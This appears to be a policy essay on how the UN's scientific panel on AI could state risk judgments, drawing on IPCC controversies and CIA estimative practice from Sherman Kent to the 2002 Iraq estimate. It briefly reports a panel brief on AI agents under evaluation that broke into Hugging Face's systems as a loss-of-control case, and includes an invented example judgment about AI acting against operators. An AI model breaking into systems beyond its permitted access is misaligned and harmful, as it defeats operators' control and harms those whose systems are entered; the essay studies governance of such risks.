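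Tony Oweke, a research fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who previously represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, is less sure that the AI panel can play the IPCC's role. *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* argues that too much government involvement damages a panel's scientific credibility, while complete isolation from governments can make its findings irrelevant to them. The IPCC deals with this by giving governments defined tasks, in which they help choose the questions, review drafts and approve the summaries. When governments designed the AI panel, developing countries wanted governments to have a modest role in guiding it, but richer countries strongly opposed any channel for political influence. The founding resolution did not specify how the panel should set its own working rules.

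The first two arguments for caution are therefore in tension. Bengio wants to avoid political approval, but such approval makes it awkward for a government to disown an IPCC summary. A delegation in Geneva that dislikes a finding about AI can truthfully say that its government never agreed to it.

The best reply is that the AI panel can report much faster than the IPCC. An IPCC cycle takes six or seven years, and Oweke writes that approving summaries has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. Ressa said that the AI panel's members, appointed in February 2026, wrote their first report in about a month and a half. A text that 190 governments had to approve sentence by sentence could not appear that fast, and the systems it described would be long out of date when it did. The panel therefore has a weaker claim on governments, but it can give them current information.

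A shared account can also include probabilities. In 2013 the IPCC's member governments approved the statement that human influence was "extremely likely" to have been the dominant cause of the warming observed since the mid-20th century, which on the IPCC's scale means a probability of at least 95%. That judgment concerned the past and rested on decades of measurements. Governments would find it much harder to agree on the odds of an unprecedented event. But the precedent suggests that rival governments object less to probabilities as such than to probabilities they cannot trace to evidence.

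Buck and colleagues also cite research on the danger that a single "correct" assessment, in their case one made by AI, could cut short public debate over what to do. An assessment by a panel of people could have the same effect. The National Taxpayers Union wanted the UN panel to show divergent views where scientists disagree, instead of the majority's position, and Bengio's other project, the International AI Safety Report, already does this.

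### A wrong date for the glaciers

The IPCC's worst embarrassment was a forecast of when the Himalayan glaciers would disappear. In the Asia chapter of its 2007 report on the impacts of climate change, it wrote that the likelihood of their disappearing by 2035 or sooner was "very high" if the Earth kept warming at the current rate. Graham Cogley and three other scientists showed in *Tracking the Source of Glacier Misinformation* (2010) that the ice would have to disappear about 25 times faster than it had between 1960 and 1999.

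The chapter's date came from a 2005 report by the environmental group WWF, which had taken it from a 1999 article in the magazine *New Scientist*. That article was based on remarks by an Indian glacier scientist, Syed Hasnain, who later described the date as speculation. No one in this chain had cited a peer-reviewed study.

The mistake went uncorrected for almost three years. In late 2009 India's environment ministry released a paper questioning the alarm about the glaciers, and the IPCC's chairman, Rajendra Pachauri, dismissed it as "voodoo science". In January 2010 the IPCC had to express regret for the paragraph. Critics called on Pachauri to resign, journalists searched the rest of the report for more mistakes, and India's environment minister said that his country could not rely on the IPCC alone. Hackers had released emails from climate scientists at a British university weeks earlier,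 so it is hard to tell how much of the lost trust was due to the glacier mistake.

The backlash was out of proportion to the error. The date appeared in one paragraph of a 938-page volume and not in the summary for policymakers. The Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency checked the report's regional chapters that year and found no errors that undermined the main conclusions. The glaciers are also in real danger, although their loss will take much longer than the IPCC had claimed.

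In March 2010 the UN Secretary-General and Pachauri asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review how the IPCC worked. In *Climate Change Assessments* (2010), the council judged the process successful overall but found that authors had not properly addressed reviewers' doubts about the glacier passage. Elsewhere in the same volume, authors had expressed high confidence in statements with little evidence, and some statements were too vague to refute easily. The council recommended that authors give numerical probabilities only for well-defined outcomes and only with enough evidence, and that they explain where each number came from. It added that IPCC leaders who strayed into advocacy could only hurt the organisation's credibility. The IPCC issued its guidance on likelihood and confidence the same year.

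The glacier sentence failed because its authors did not check their source, so the affair does not prove, as defenders of caution claim, that a panel should publish only what it can document. An intelligence analyst with a thirdhand remark from one scientist would have been expected to write "low confidence" and explain why, so readers would have known how little to rely on it. The sentence also met the British standard for a judgment that someone can check, so glacier scientists could show it was wrong. The InterAcademy Council also complained about statements that nobody could refute, which are safer for the author but not for the reader.

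A good reply is that being wrong does more damage to a scientific panel than to an intelligence service. A government owns its intelligence service and still needs it after a failure. American agencies were badly wrong about Iraq's weapons in 2002, and presidents kept asking them for estimates. A scientific panel has no guaranteed audience. Its influence depends on readers, some of them hostile, believing that everything in its report has passed the same test, so one exposed error casts doubt on the sound findings around it. Leaving out a real danger also does harm, but the harm is harder to see, and people don't call for the chairman to resign over an omission.

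This asymmetry applies at least as strongly to AI, because the public debate already contains predictions of disaster by a particular date. The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*, an AFP report, quotes Jacob Coxon, a former employee of the AI company Anthropic, as saying that developers believed the technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Asked about such statements on 21 September 2026, Joëlle Barral, a member of the UN panel, said that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Sceptics may discount her remark because she is an executive at Google DeepMind, one of the companies building the technology. By Oweke's count, four of the panel's 40 experts work mainly for large American technology companies. Bengio, who is usually among the more worried scientists, gave a reason for restraint that does not depend on anyone's employer. If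 scientists shout "very loudly", he said, other people can shout just as loudly.

On the same day, the panel published a brief that shows how he would like to proceed instead. The brief examines how AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the press release, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio states that the three conditions for a loss of control had all come together in a real system, not a laboratory. The panel kept this finding separate from its discussion of where the same mechanisms could lead. It did not predict a severe loss of control, nor did it treat that uncertainty as evidence that the systems would remain controllable.

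If the panel had given a date and nothing had happened by then, critics could have used the failed forecast to dismiss the incident too. Working quickly also makes mistakes more likely, and the panel depends on being right. Oweke notes that its thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports, and this one came out as an "advance unedited version". The IPCC missed a bad source even though it had years to find it.

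### Policies for every plausible future

Bengio also argued that officials should choose policies that hold up whichever path AI takes, since nobody knows which one it will be. At the July briefing he called himself agnostic on the question. He said that some researchers think progress has reached a plateau, although he saw no evidence for this, while others think the exponential trend will probably continue.

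This method can work without probabilities. One version, which the statistician Leonard Savage set out in 1951, uses "regret", meaning how much worse a policy turns out than the best policy for the future that actually happens. The table below gives invented costs for three policies on the four paths the OECD described. The "Prepare" policy could mean paying for testing laboratories and emergency plans.

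| Policy | Stall | Slowdown | Steady progress | Acceleration | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 5 | 30 | 100 | 80 |
| Prepare | 5 | 6 | 15 | 50 | 30 |
| Strict limits | 40 | 35 | 25 | 20 | 40 |

If progress accelerates, strict limits are the best policy and cost 20, so a government that waited has a regret of 100 − 20 = 80. If progress stalls, waiting costs nothing and strict limits have a regret of 40. The largest regret from preparing is 30, which is lower than for either other policy. A government that follows Savage's rule therefore prepares, without having to judge how likely any of the four paths is.

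The method is attractive when probability estimates are poor, but it makes no use of good ones. If a stall and an acceleration were the only possibilities, and an acceleration had a 60% chance, strict limits would have an expected loss of 28, against 32 for preparing. If an acceleration had a 5% chance, waiting would have the lowest expected loss. The method gives the same answer in both cases because it doesn't take probabilities into account.

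The rule is also very sensitive to the list of futures. If an acceleration would cost 1,000 after waiting and 500 after preparing, with the rest of the table unchanged, the largest regret from preparing rises to 480 and the rule recommends strict limits, even if an acceleration is extremely unlikely. Somebody therefore has to decide which futures are plausible enough to list, which is itself a rough judgment of likelihood. Defenders can fairly answer that deciding whether a future is worth considering is easier than choosing between a probability of 5% and one of 15%.

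In 2001, climate scientists publicly disputed whether the IPCC should assign probabilities to its scenarios of future greenhouse gas emissions. The year before, it had published 40 of them, built around four stories about how the world might develop, and had declined to say how likely any of them was. Its 2001 assessment used these scenarios to project warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C between 1990 and 2100. A government would prepare very differently for 1.4°C than for 5.8°C.

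Stephen Schneider (2001), a climate scientist at Stanford, objected in *What Is 'Dangerous' Climate Change?* that officials cannot weigh a risk without some idea of its probability. If the specialists would not supply one, users would make up their own, for instance by treating every scenario as equally likely. He thought subjective probabilities from experts who openly explained them would be better than guesses from people who knew less.

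Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic (2001) replied in *Identifying Dangers in an Uncertain Climate*. Nakicenovic had led the work on the scenarios. They argued that probability in the natural sciences rests on frequencies from repeated measurements, whereas future emissions depend on population, technology and political decisions that will happen once, so there are no frequencies to observe. To them, a scenario was an "if, then" statement about what follows from certain choices. They feared that expert probabilities would hide real uncertainty behind an invented consensus.

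Schneider was proved right about how people would behave. Within months, Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper treated the scenarios as equally likely in *Interpretation of High Projections for Global-Mean Warming* (2001) and calculated a 90% chance that warming without climate policies would fall between 1.7 and 4.9°C. In 2020, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters complained in *Emissions – the 'Business as Usual' Story Is Misleading* that researchers and journalists had been presenting a later worst-case scenario as the expected future. The IPCC's 2021 report still attached no general likelihoods to its scenarios, but it noted that the likelihood of the highest-emission ones was considered low.

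A minister could easily treat every AI scenario as equally likely, and would then give an acceleration in AI progress a 25% chance on the OECD's list of four scenarios but a 20% chance on the British government's list of five.

Grübler and Nakicenovic's point about human choices also applies to AI. How quickly AI develops depends partly on how much companies invest and what governments allow, and an official forecast might itself change those decisions. But much of the uncertainty about AI has nothing to do with choice. Whether more computing power will keep producing better systems, and whether present training methods tend to give those systems goals that nobody intended, are technical questions whose answers nobody yet knows. The nearest equivalent in climate science is how much the planet warms for a given amount of carbon dioxide, and the IPCC gives probabilities for that.

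IPCC reports combine the two approaches. They leave the choice between emission paths open and state how likely various amounts of warming are on each. The 2021 report gave a "very likely" range of 1.0 to 1.8°C above pre-industrial temperatures by the end of the century for the lowest of five main scenarios, and 3.3 to 5.7°C for the highest. A reader who disagrees with the IPCC about politics can still use both ranges.

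An AI panel could in principle do the same, for example by judging how likely a serious loss of control would be if progress continued at its present rate and companies kept their current safeguards. It would have no equivalent of a climate model, so its answer would depend much more on expert judgment. But the objection that human choices have no frequencies would no longer apply, because the scenario would specify those choices.

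## The case for making a judgment anyway

Most questions that governments ask intelligence services concern events that will happen once or never, so analysts have no frequencies to count. Grübler and Nakicenovic left probabilities out of their emission scenarios for that reason, but intelligence analysts answer the questions anyway. The best-known defender of this practice is Sherman Kent, a Yale historian who joined the CIA in 1950 and led its Office of National Estimates until he retired at the end of 1967.

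### What "serious possibility" meant

In March 1951 the American agencies issued an estimate on whether the Soviet Union's satellite states would invade Yugoslavia, whose communist leaders had broken with Stalin. The analysts wrote that they could not determine what Moscow was likely to do, but that an attack in 1951 "should be considered a serious possibility".

A few days later, as Kent recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), the head of the State Department's planning staff asked him what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, because he and his colleagues had taken it to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the Board of National Estimates, the senior group that had worked on the text. The least worried member had meant about 20 to 80, and the most worried 80 to 20.

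The Board had agreed on the wording of the estimate but not on the odds of an attack. If sending Yugoslavia weapons made sense only when the chance of an attack was above 50%, one member's odds would have justified sending them and another's would have ruled it out, yet both could have cited the same estimate. Kent was more shaken that the Board members had misunderstood one another than that the State Department had misunderstood them. This was the office's 29th estimate, and he wondered how many of the others contained the same false agreement.

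In a follow-up the same year, *NIE 29 1* (1951), the analysts wrote that developments did not seem to warrant concluding that an attack would take place in 1951, but repeated that it was a "serious possibility". No attack came. Nobody could tell from this whether the original estimate had been good, because "serious possibility" could mean odds of 20 to 80, which fit the outcome quite well, or 80 to 20, which fit it badly.

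Kent and a colleague on the Board, the lawyer Maxwell Foster, drew up a chart that tied words to odds. They first gave numbers to 11 phrases, then saw that their evidence could not support such fine distinctions. The second version had five bands, from "almost certain" (about 93%, give or take 6) down to "almost certainly not" (about 7%, give or take 5). The official scales British and American analysts now use follow the same idea.

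Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the "poets", objected that artificial definitions gave language a bogus precision and that readers would ignore them. Kent admitted that many readers would, and he gave up trying to have the chart printed in every estimate. David Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a survey that appeared alongside Kent's essay, found general agreement on what "probable" meant but much disagreement about other terms.

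### If the analyst declines

Even with better vocabulary, an analyst who lacks good evidence has to decide whether to answer at all. Kent wrote that estimating "is what you do when you do not know" in a 1968 essay, which the CIA reprinted in *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates*.

Kent's example was an official who needs to know how many long-range missiles China will have in mid-1970. The analyst cannot know, and the Chinese government may not have decided. The official replies that he must have a figure for his planning, that nobody expects it to be very accurate, and that if the analysts refuse he will ask people who know far less. Kent called this a mixture of blackmail and flattery. His office still accepted such requests, "but with grave reservations".

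The official's threat contains a good argument. He will either pay for missile defences or not, whatever the analyst does. Either choice implies a judgment about whether the missile threat is likely enough to justify the cost, even if nobody writes that judgment down. An analyst who declines to give odds leaves the official to use his own, or to borrow them from someone who knows less and may have something to sell. It is better for the analyst to give odds and state how weak their basis is. Stephen Schneider made much the same argument about climate scenarios in 2001, and outsiders then assigned the probabilities that the IPCC had withheld.

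This argument depends on the analyst knowing more than whoever would make the judgment instead. That was often a safe assumption in Kent's day, because his analysts had seen photographs and reports that outsiders had not. AI panels work mostly from published research, and companies know more than the panels about their own newest systems. But the companies have an interest in the answer, and a minister knows less than either the companies or the panels. A panel's advantage is therefore probably smaller than the CIA's was on Soviet bombers, though it still knows more than most of the people it writes for.

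Knowing more about a subject doesn't guarantee good forecasts of it. *Beacon and Warning* (2018), a history of Kent's office, argues that the office's estimates were often wrong and that the experts he revered did poorly as forecasters. In its most famous failure, the office judged in September 1962 that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put nuclear missiles in Cuba, weeks before American aircraft photographed them there. Kent answered that nobody could be expected to foresee exactly when an enemy would make "a dramatically wrong decision". Donald Steury, who introduced the CIA's collection, agreed that erratic behaviour is unpredictable, but argued that analysts can still recognise the conditions that produce it and warn about them. Similarly, AI researchers may be unable to say when a company will release an unsafe system, but they can see whether competition is pushing companies to hurry.

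Kent did not think that analysts could put odds on everything. Where something important was neither certain nor impossible, and the evidence supported no odds, he wanted them to write only that it was "possible". They were never to add an adjective, as the Yugoslav estimate had. He counted "may", "might" and "could" as synonyms. By his rules, the UN panel's phrase "may lead to catastrophic outcomes" is legitimate if its members tried to agree on odds and could not.

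He added, however, that a bare "possible" would alert readers to the need for contingency plans only if analysts did not also use it often for matters of little consequence. If a report uses "may" for minor and grave dangers alike, the word no longer alerts readers to the grave ones.

In the 1968 essay Kent compared an estimate to a pyramid, with established facts at the base and the answer the reader wants at the top. The analyst reasons upwards from the facts until they no longer support the next step. He can then extrapolate to a conclusion, or stop and describe the few possibilities that remain. The lower he stops, the less useful the estimate is, and Kent thought the least satisfactory estimates often ended where the facts did. He also described a less honest course, in which the writer foresees that the conclusion will make him seem unpatriotic or hurt his department's budget, and quietly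 backs away from it. A reader given an estimate without a conclusion can't tell whether the writer lacked evidence or feared the consequences of stating one.

### From a question to a key judgment

A National Intelligence Estimate usually begins with a question from outside the agencies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *National Intelligence Estimates* describes the process as it stood around 2008. Once the Director of National Intelligence authorises the request, the National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts, takes charge of it. One of the council's officers writes the terms of reference, a short paper that sets the key questions, the drafters and the deadline, and sends it to the agencies for comment. Requesters don't always know what they want to learn, and in the 1950s Kent's office sometimes had to go back to them with a draft of this paper to find out.

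The officer then picks a lead drafter, or, according to the Belfer Center's *National Intelligence Estimates*, analysts from several agencies write the first text together. Specialists in each agency comment on the draft, and agency representatives meet to debate it, a step the agencies call coordination. The CIA's clandestine service checks whether the human sources are reliable. The officer may also include opinions from experts outside government. Finally, the heads of the agencies meet as the National Intelligence Board, approve the text and send it to the person who asked for it, the president and the relevant members of Congress.

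Policymakers choose the question, though the analysts may widen it if they think it is too narrow. Policymakers take no part in the drafting or coordination, and a declassified CIA account of the process describes their exclusion as a safeguard for the agencies' independence.

An intelligence estimate opens with key judgments, its main answers, each with a likelihood and often a level of confidence. The Congressional Research Service (2008) quotes two from the 2007 estimate on Iran. The analysts judged with high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in the autumn of 2003, and with moderate-to-high confidence that it was "keeping open the option" of developing such weapons. The second finding tempers the first, so a president who read only the first would have been badly informed. Both answer questions he would have needed to settle, and the confidence levels show him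 which answer is better supported.

An intelligence estimate is also a consensus product. As many as 17 agencies and departments may take part, and the main text represents the view of all that do not object. Drafting can take longer than it did for the UN panel's first report; the Iran estimate took 17 months. If requiring many contributors to agree tends to make a text blander, it should do so here too.

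An intelligence estimate differs from an AI panel's report in two ways. Its terms of reference set a question that the analysts have to answer, even if no one has published good research on it, whereas an AI panel has a mandate to assess a field and can decide that a question is not ready to be assessed. Also, an agency that rejects a key judgment in the estimate can have its own answer printed.

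### What the losers may print

Intelligence estimates have made room for dissent since the first ones in 1950. The Director of Central Intelligence, who then headed the CIA and oversaw the other agencies, had the final say on each estimate. The military and State Department intelligence chiefs could try to change his mind but could not outvote him, and he could not force them to agree. A chief who still disagreed could put his own view in a footnote, which allowed the main text to be definite. Without footnotes, the director would have had to bargain until every chief could sign, and the result would often have been too vague to be useful.

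Some of these dissents were self-interested. In the late 1950s, Kent's office expected the Soviet Union to enlarge its heavy-bomber force only modestly, while the US Air Force, which wanted a large heavy-bomber fleet of its own, forecast a large increase. The Navy objected to suggestions that North Vietnam was supplying its forces in the south by sea, because Navy ships were responsible for stopping that traffic. Since the footnotes named the dissenting office, readers could allow for such motives. Named dissents on an AI panel would let readers do the same for members who work for an AI company or campaign against one.

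The National Security Act requires estimates to include alternative views "whenever the Council considers appropriate", as the Congressional Research Service notes. Dissent is therefore not an absolute legal right, because the council that manages the draft has some say over those views. The CIA describes a broader right, under which any agency can dissent from any or all parts of an estimate.

Robert Carlin, who led the Northeast Asia division of the State Department's intelligence bureau until 2002, doubted that flagging disagreements did much good. *Spooks and the Art of the Dissenting Footnote* (2005) was his response to a presidential commission that wanted analysts to flag their disagreements clearly. He wrote that the idea came up now and again but rarely seemed to work. The strongest support for his doubts is the estimate that the commission was investigating.

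### Iraq's weapons, October 2002

In September 2002, as Congress debated whether to authorise a war against Iraq, several members of the Senate intelligence committee asked the intelligence agencies for an estimate of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. The agencies had never written one devoted to the subject, according to the committee's later account, *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*. Senator Dianne Feinstein told the director that an estimate was vital to the decision. The analysts finished it in less than three weeks, and Congress voted to authorise the war soon afterwards.

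The table shows four of the estimate's judgments beside what investigators found after the invasion.

| Judgment | How firmly the analysts held it | Best-known dissent | After the invasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq has chemical and biological weapons | High confidence | None | Investigators found no stockpiles |
| Iraq does not yet have a nuclear weapon | Moderate confidence | None | Correct |
| Iraq has restarted its nuclear weapons programme | Stated as a fact | State Department: too little evidence | It had not |
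| Iraq is developing drones to deliver biological weapons | "Probably" | Air Force: an unlikely use for such aircraft | Investigators found no firm evidence of this |

The analysts wrongly judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and they were more confident of this than of their correct judgment that it had no nuclear weapon. Both of the best-known dissents were well founded. The State Department's intelligence bureau also doubted that a large shipment of aluminium tubes was meant for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. That claim was an important part of the case that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme.

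In July 2004 the Senate committee concluded that most of the estimate's major judgments "either overstated, or were not supported by" the reports behind them. The agencies had no human sources inside Iraq after UN weapons inspectors left in 1998. In the committee's view, analysts assumed that Iraq had the weapons, read ambiguous evidence as confirmation and played down the evidence against it. One of the people who made the estimate, whose defence of it ProCon reprints, later insisted that the team had been "on solid ground".

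The estimate's first lines make that hard to accept. The National Intelligence Council's *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002) states without qualification that "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons", yet a few lines later the analysts admit that they lack specific information on many key aspects of Iraq's programmes. Kent had reserved plain statements of fact for things like the length of a runway in an aerial photograph. He wanted "almost certainly" where strong but circumstantial evidence suggested that the runway belonged to a military airfield, and even that phrase would have been too strong for the claim about Iraq's weapons.

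A defender of estimates can therefore say that the authors broke Kent's rules and that the answer is to follow them, but that is only part of the answer. Writing "almost certainly has" would have been more honest that the claim was a judgment, but the claim would still have been wrong, and senators would probably have read it the same way. Coordination among the agencies did not help much, because most of them started from the same assumption and the same thin reports, so their agreement added little support.

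Three days after the classified estimate, the CIA published a shorter paper for the public that was worded even more firmly. The classified version began "We judge that Iraq has continued" its programmes, while the CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002) began "Iraq has continued". The public opening also omitted the admission about missing information and the note directing readers to the State Department's dissent. The key judgments in the two documents were close in substance, and *White Paper on Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs*, an excerpt from the Senate committee's report, describes them as almost identical. The Parliament of Australia's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* later reprinted the judgments with the missing words marked.

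The affair damages Kent's main argument more than his rules of style. He assumed that if analysts kept quiet, people who knew less would supply the answer. In 2002, officials who favoured a war were already making public claims about Iraq's weapons. The estimate gave most of those claims the authority of the intelligence agencies instead of replacing them with better ones, and President Bush cited it in making his case. The analysts would have served Congress better by writing only that they had no reliable sources in Iraq and could not tell whether it had restarted its nuclear programme.

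But that answer would also have been an estimate, with low confidence, and the agencies had the information to write it. Senators could also learn from the full document that the State Department's own analysts thought the nuclear evidence insufficient, which a text limited to agreed findings would have left out. As Carlin would have predicted, the dissent did not prevent the war, but it gave a sceptical senator a reason from inside the government to vote against it.

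### The rules after Iraq

Congress created the Office of the Director of National Intelligence in 2004, partly because of these failures. In 2007 the office issued Directive 203, its standards for analysts, and in 2015 it added the probability scale that American agencies now use. The directive requires analysts to describe how good their sources are, explain their uncertainty, separate information from assumptions and judgments, and consider alternative explanations. The Iraq estimate did badly on each of these points.

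The way estimates were produced also changed. The clandestine service's check on sources became compulsory, and the director's office promised to highlight and explain differences between agencies. The presidential commission had complained that vague language could hide cases where dissenters knew more than the majority. The aluminium tubes were such a case, since the Department of Energy, which employed the government's centrifuge experts, also doubted that the tubes were for centrifuges.

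The Iran estimate of 2007 was the first prominent test of the new approach. It ran to about 140 pages, with detailed notes on sources and alternative hypotheses, and analysts reviewed it again when new intelligence arrived in June 2007. When the director, Michael McConnell, released the judgment that Iran had halted its weapons programme, some observers accused the agencies of trying to head off a war with Iran, which officials denied. McConnell and Thomas Fingar, who chaired the National Intelligence Council, then resisted publishing further key judgments.

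Their reluctance shows that intelligence estimates are frank partly because analysts usually write them in secret. The UN panel publishes everything it writes, and its members have no agency to protect them when a judgment becomes unpopular. A panel that adopted the analysts' methods would have to use them under more public pressure than the CIA normally faces.

### An estimate on AI

Most estimates stay classified, so outsiders can't tell from published documents whether American agencies have written one on AI. An estimate with the usual scope would leave out much of what the AI panels discuss. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates* says these documents cover foreign developments and do not directly compare American capabilities with those of other countries. An estimate could address whether China will use AI to plan cyber attacks, but would not normally address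 whether a system built in California could escape its developer's control, although American companies make many of the most advanced systems. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has published graded judgments on AI, but only about cyber attacks.

An AI panel could write such a judgment itself. The example below uses the American scale to rewrite the part of the UN panel's "catastrophic outcomes" sentence about AI systems that nobody can reliably control.

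> **The event, odds and dissent in this illustration are invented.** We judge that it is very unlikely (5–20%) that an AI system acting against its operators' instructions will cause more than $10 billion of damage by the end of 2030. We have low confidence in this judgment because our evidence comes mainly from laboratory tests and a small number of incidents, and because companies may change their safeguards considerably before 2030. Five members hold an alternative view and judge that such an event is unlikely (20–45%). They expect companies to give AI systems wide access to computer networks before researchers learn how to control them, and they would lower their estimate if companies began to restrict that access.

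This version defines a catastrophe, sets a date and gives odds, so readers can check it in 2031. They can also use it to decide whether safeguards are worth buying. If safeguards costing $1 billion would prevent the whole $10 billion loss, they are worth buying once the chance of that loss is above 10%. The majority's range lies on both sides of that threshold, while the dissenters' range is well above it. A government would therefore want to know which group is right, and the dissenters have told it what evidence would change their minds.

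The new version has drawbacks too. It omits misuse, which the panel's sentence covered, and its $10 billion threshold treats an expensive accident and the end of civilisation alike, so the panel would need several judgments to replace one sentence. The wording also makes the dissent sound milder than it is. Kent pointed out in 1964 that a 30% chance of something important is highly significant, but that a writer who calls it "unlikely" will probably sound more dismissive than he intends. He suggested using a few more words. The dissenters could write that the chance is about one in three, which is within their range and much harder to ignore.

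A sceptical member could object that the panel has no basis for choosing between 5% and 20%, let alone for defending the choice in public. The objection may be right, and it is easy to test. Kent asked each member of the Board what odds they had meant by "serious possibility". Bengio and Ressa could ask the other 38 members what odds they had in mind, and by what date, when they agreed to "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". If most of the answers fell between 5% and 15%, the panel would have a judgment that it had left out of its report. If they ranged from 0.1% to 60%, the members would know that they had agreed only on the words, and they could publish the spread or keep "may" and explain that they could not agree on odds.

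## Does the need for agreement make assessments understate danger?

If the members of the UN panel privately put very different odds on a catastrophe, any sentence they publish together has to be acceptable to all of them. Maria Ressa described this effect at the briefing on 1 July 2026, telling reporters that they were getting "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", according to the United Nations transcript. She explained that 40 scientists who have to agree do not drift towards the most alarming claim, because the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation.

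She said that members had built "toward the center", but also that they had written down the minimum they all agreed on. When opinions in a group vary widely, the centre can be far above the minimum, and a government might act on one and ignore the other.

### What forty people can sign

Suppose the 40 members consider one well-defined harm by one date. Ten of them put its chance at 2%, 20 put it at 15% and ten put it at 50%. The average is

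(10 × 2 + 20 × 15 + 10 × 50) / 40 = 20.5%

and the median is 15%. Suppose also that a government should pay for protection if the chance is above 10%, as in the case of the flood barrier. Three-quarters of the panel think it is. But if the panel publishes only what every member accepts, the strongest "at least" statement it can make is "at least 2%". A minister who took that for the panel's best guess would do nothing.

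| Sentence | Members who can sign it |
|---|---|
| The chance is at least 2% | 40 |
| The chance is at least 15% | 30 |
| The chance is below 10% | 10 |
| The chance is at most 15% | 30 |
| The chance is between 2% and 50% | 40 |
| Thirty of us put the chance above 10% | 40 |

The need for unanimity also keeps reassuring claims out of an assessment. The ten least worried members would like to write "below 10%", but the other 30 would refuse. The lowest upper limit everyone accepts is 50%.

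All 40 members could sign "between 2% and 50%", which doesn't understate the danger. The minister can see from it that the panel has not settled whether the chance is above the threshold. They could also all sign the last sentence in the table, because it is a fact about the panel. A member who believes in 2% can agree that 30 of her colleagues do not. So whether unanimity leads to understatement depends on the kind of sentence members vote on. The risk of understatement comes from publishing the lower limit alone, or from letting readers mistake it for an estimate.

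The UN panel's phrase "may lead to catastrophic outcomes" would also get 40 signatures in this example, because a member who puts the probability of catastrophe at 2% and one who puts it at 50% could both accept "may". The phrase is vague, but that is different from understating the danger.

The published figure also depends on how much agreement is required. If 30 signatures are enough, the panel can publish "at least 15%", but if it needs 31, it has to go back to 2%. The UN panel's disclaimer requires only broad agreement and lets members reject individual points, so its formal rule is looser than Ressa's description. Under her stricter version, a single member can set the lower limit. If one of the ten members at 2% had said 0.01%, the average would fall only from 20.5% to 20.45% and the median would not change, but the highest "at least" figure that everyone could sign would fall to 0.01%.

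Naomi Oreskes, Michael Oppenheimer and Dale Jamieson, who have studied how scientists write assessments, describe a related problem in Scientific American's *Scientists Have Been Underestimating the Pace of Climate Change*. In their example, most members of a group think an answer lies between 1 and 10, while a few think it could be as high as 100. Everyone accepts 1 to 10 as possible and only a few accept 100, so the group reports 1 to 10. They call the pressure behind this "univocality", the felt need to speak with one voice.

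But the few never agreed that 10 was the upper limit. The group has reported the overlap between its members' ranges as if it were the full range of their opinions, which runs from 1 to 100. Climate scientists made a very similar mistake with sea level.

### Sea level in the 2007 report

In 2007 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres this century. The figures covered the expansion of seawater as it warms, the melting of mountain glaciers, and melting at the surface of the ice sheets on Greenland and Antarctica. The IPCC assumed that the ice sheets would keep sliding into the ocean at roughly the recent rate, because it had no model it trusted to predict any acceleration. The rise from that acceleration could be very large. The West Antarctic ice sheet alone holds enough ice to raise the sea by about 5 metres, and in the decade before the report scientists had watched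 parts of it change much faster than their models predicted.

*Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) lists four options the IPCC authors had. They could have used the ice-sheet models and explained what was wrong with them, printed several rough estimates side by side, or presented their range as a probable lower bound. They chose the fourth option, which was to publish a range that left out future changes in ice flow and to note the omission.

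The third option would have been to present the same numbers as a lower limit: "At least 18 to 59 centimetres, because we have left out a process that could add much more." Even the most worried glaciologist could have signed that statement. Instead, the IPCC printed a range with an upper end, which made it easy for readers to treat 59 centimetres as the worst case.

Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007), in *The Limits of Consensus*, argued that the IPCC's emphasis on consensus had directed attention to expected outcomes, and that the numbers for those outcomes then became fixed in policymakers' minds. According to excerpts published by Grist, the top of the IPCC's 2007 range for sea-level rise was lower than the top of its 2001 range, so the official uncertainty had shrunk just as scientists were learning that their models missed something important. The critics thought the IPCC could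 have used other methods, such as asking experts for their estimates.

They also pointed to ozone depletion as a precedent. In the 1970s and early 1980s, projections of damage to the ozone layer left out chemical reactions that most researchers had discounted. Some scientists worried about these reactions, but assessments played the problem down until 1985, when researchers reported a large hole over Antarctica. The omitted reactions turned out to explain it.

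IPCC authors rejected the criticism in a letter summarised in India Environment Portal's *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008). They called it misleading to suggest that a premature drive for consensus had led them to understate the risk, and noted that the summary for policymakers acknowledged the missing ice dynamics in words. Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues replied in *Response* (2008) that readers remember a number in a prominent table and often ignore the qualification, and that people were frequently citing 59 centimetres without it.

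The critics were right about how people read the report, but it is harder to tell whether the need for agreement was to blame. Richard Alley, a glaciologist and one of the report's lead authors, said at the time that many people had wanted the IPCC to extrapolate, but "we dug our heels in" because the authors did not know enough to give an answer. Someone writing alone could have made the same judgment about the evidence. Several authors later told Brysse's team that they had made the best decision possible with the information they had.

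Oreskes and her co-authors found signs that agreement did influence what the IPCC wrote about West Antarctica. Nearly all the experts accepted that the ice sheet could disintegrate. Some thought this lay far in the future, others thought it might happen sooner, and others thought the data were too poor to estimate the short-term risk. But everyone agreed that if the ice sheet did not disintegrate soon, it probably would in the long run. They therefore wrote about the long run, which gave readers the impression that the danger was not imminent.

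### Reticence before anyone meets

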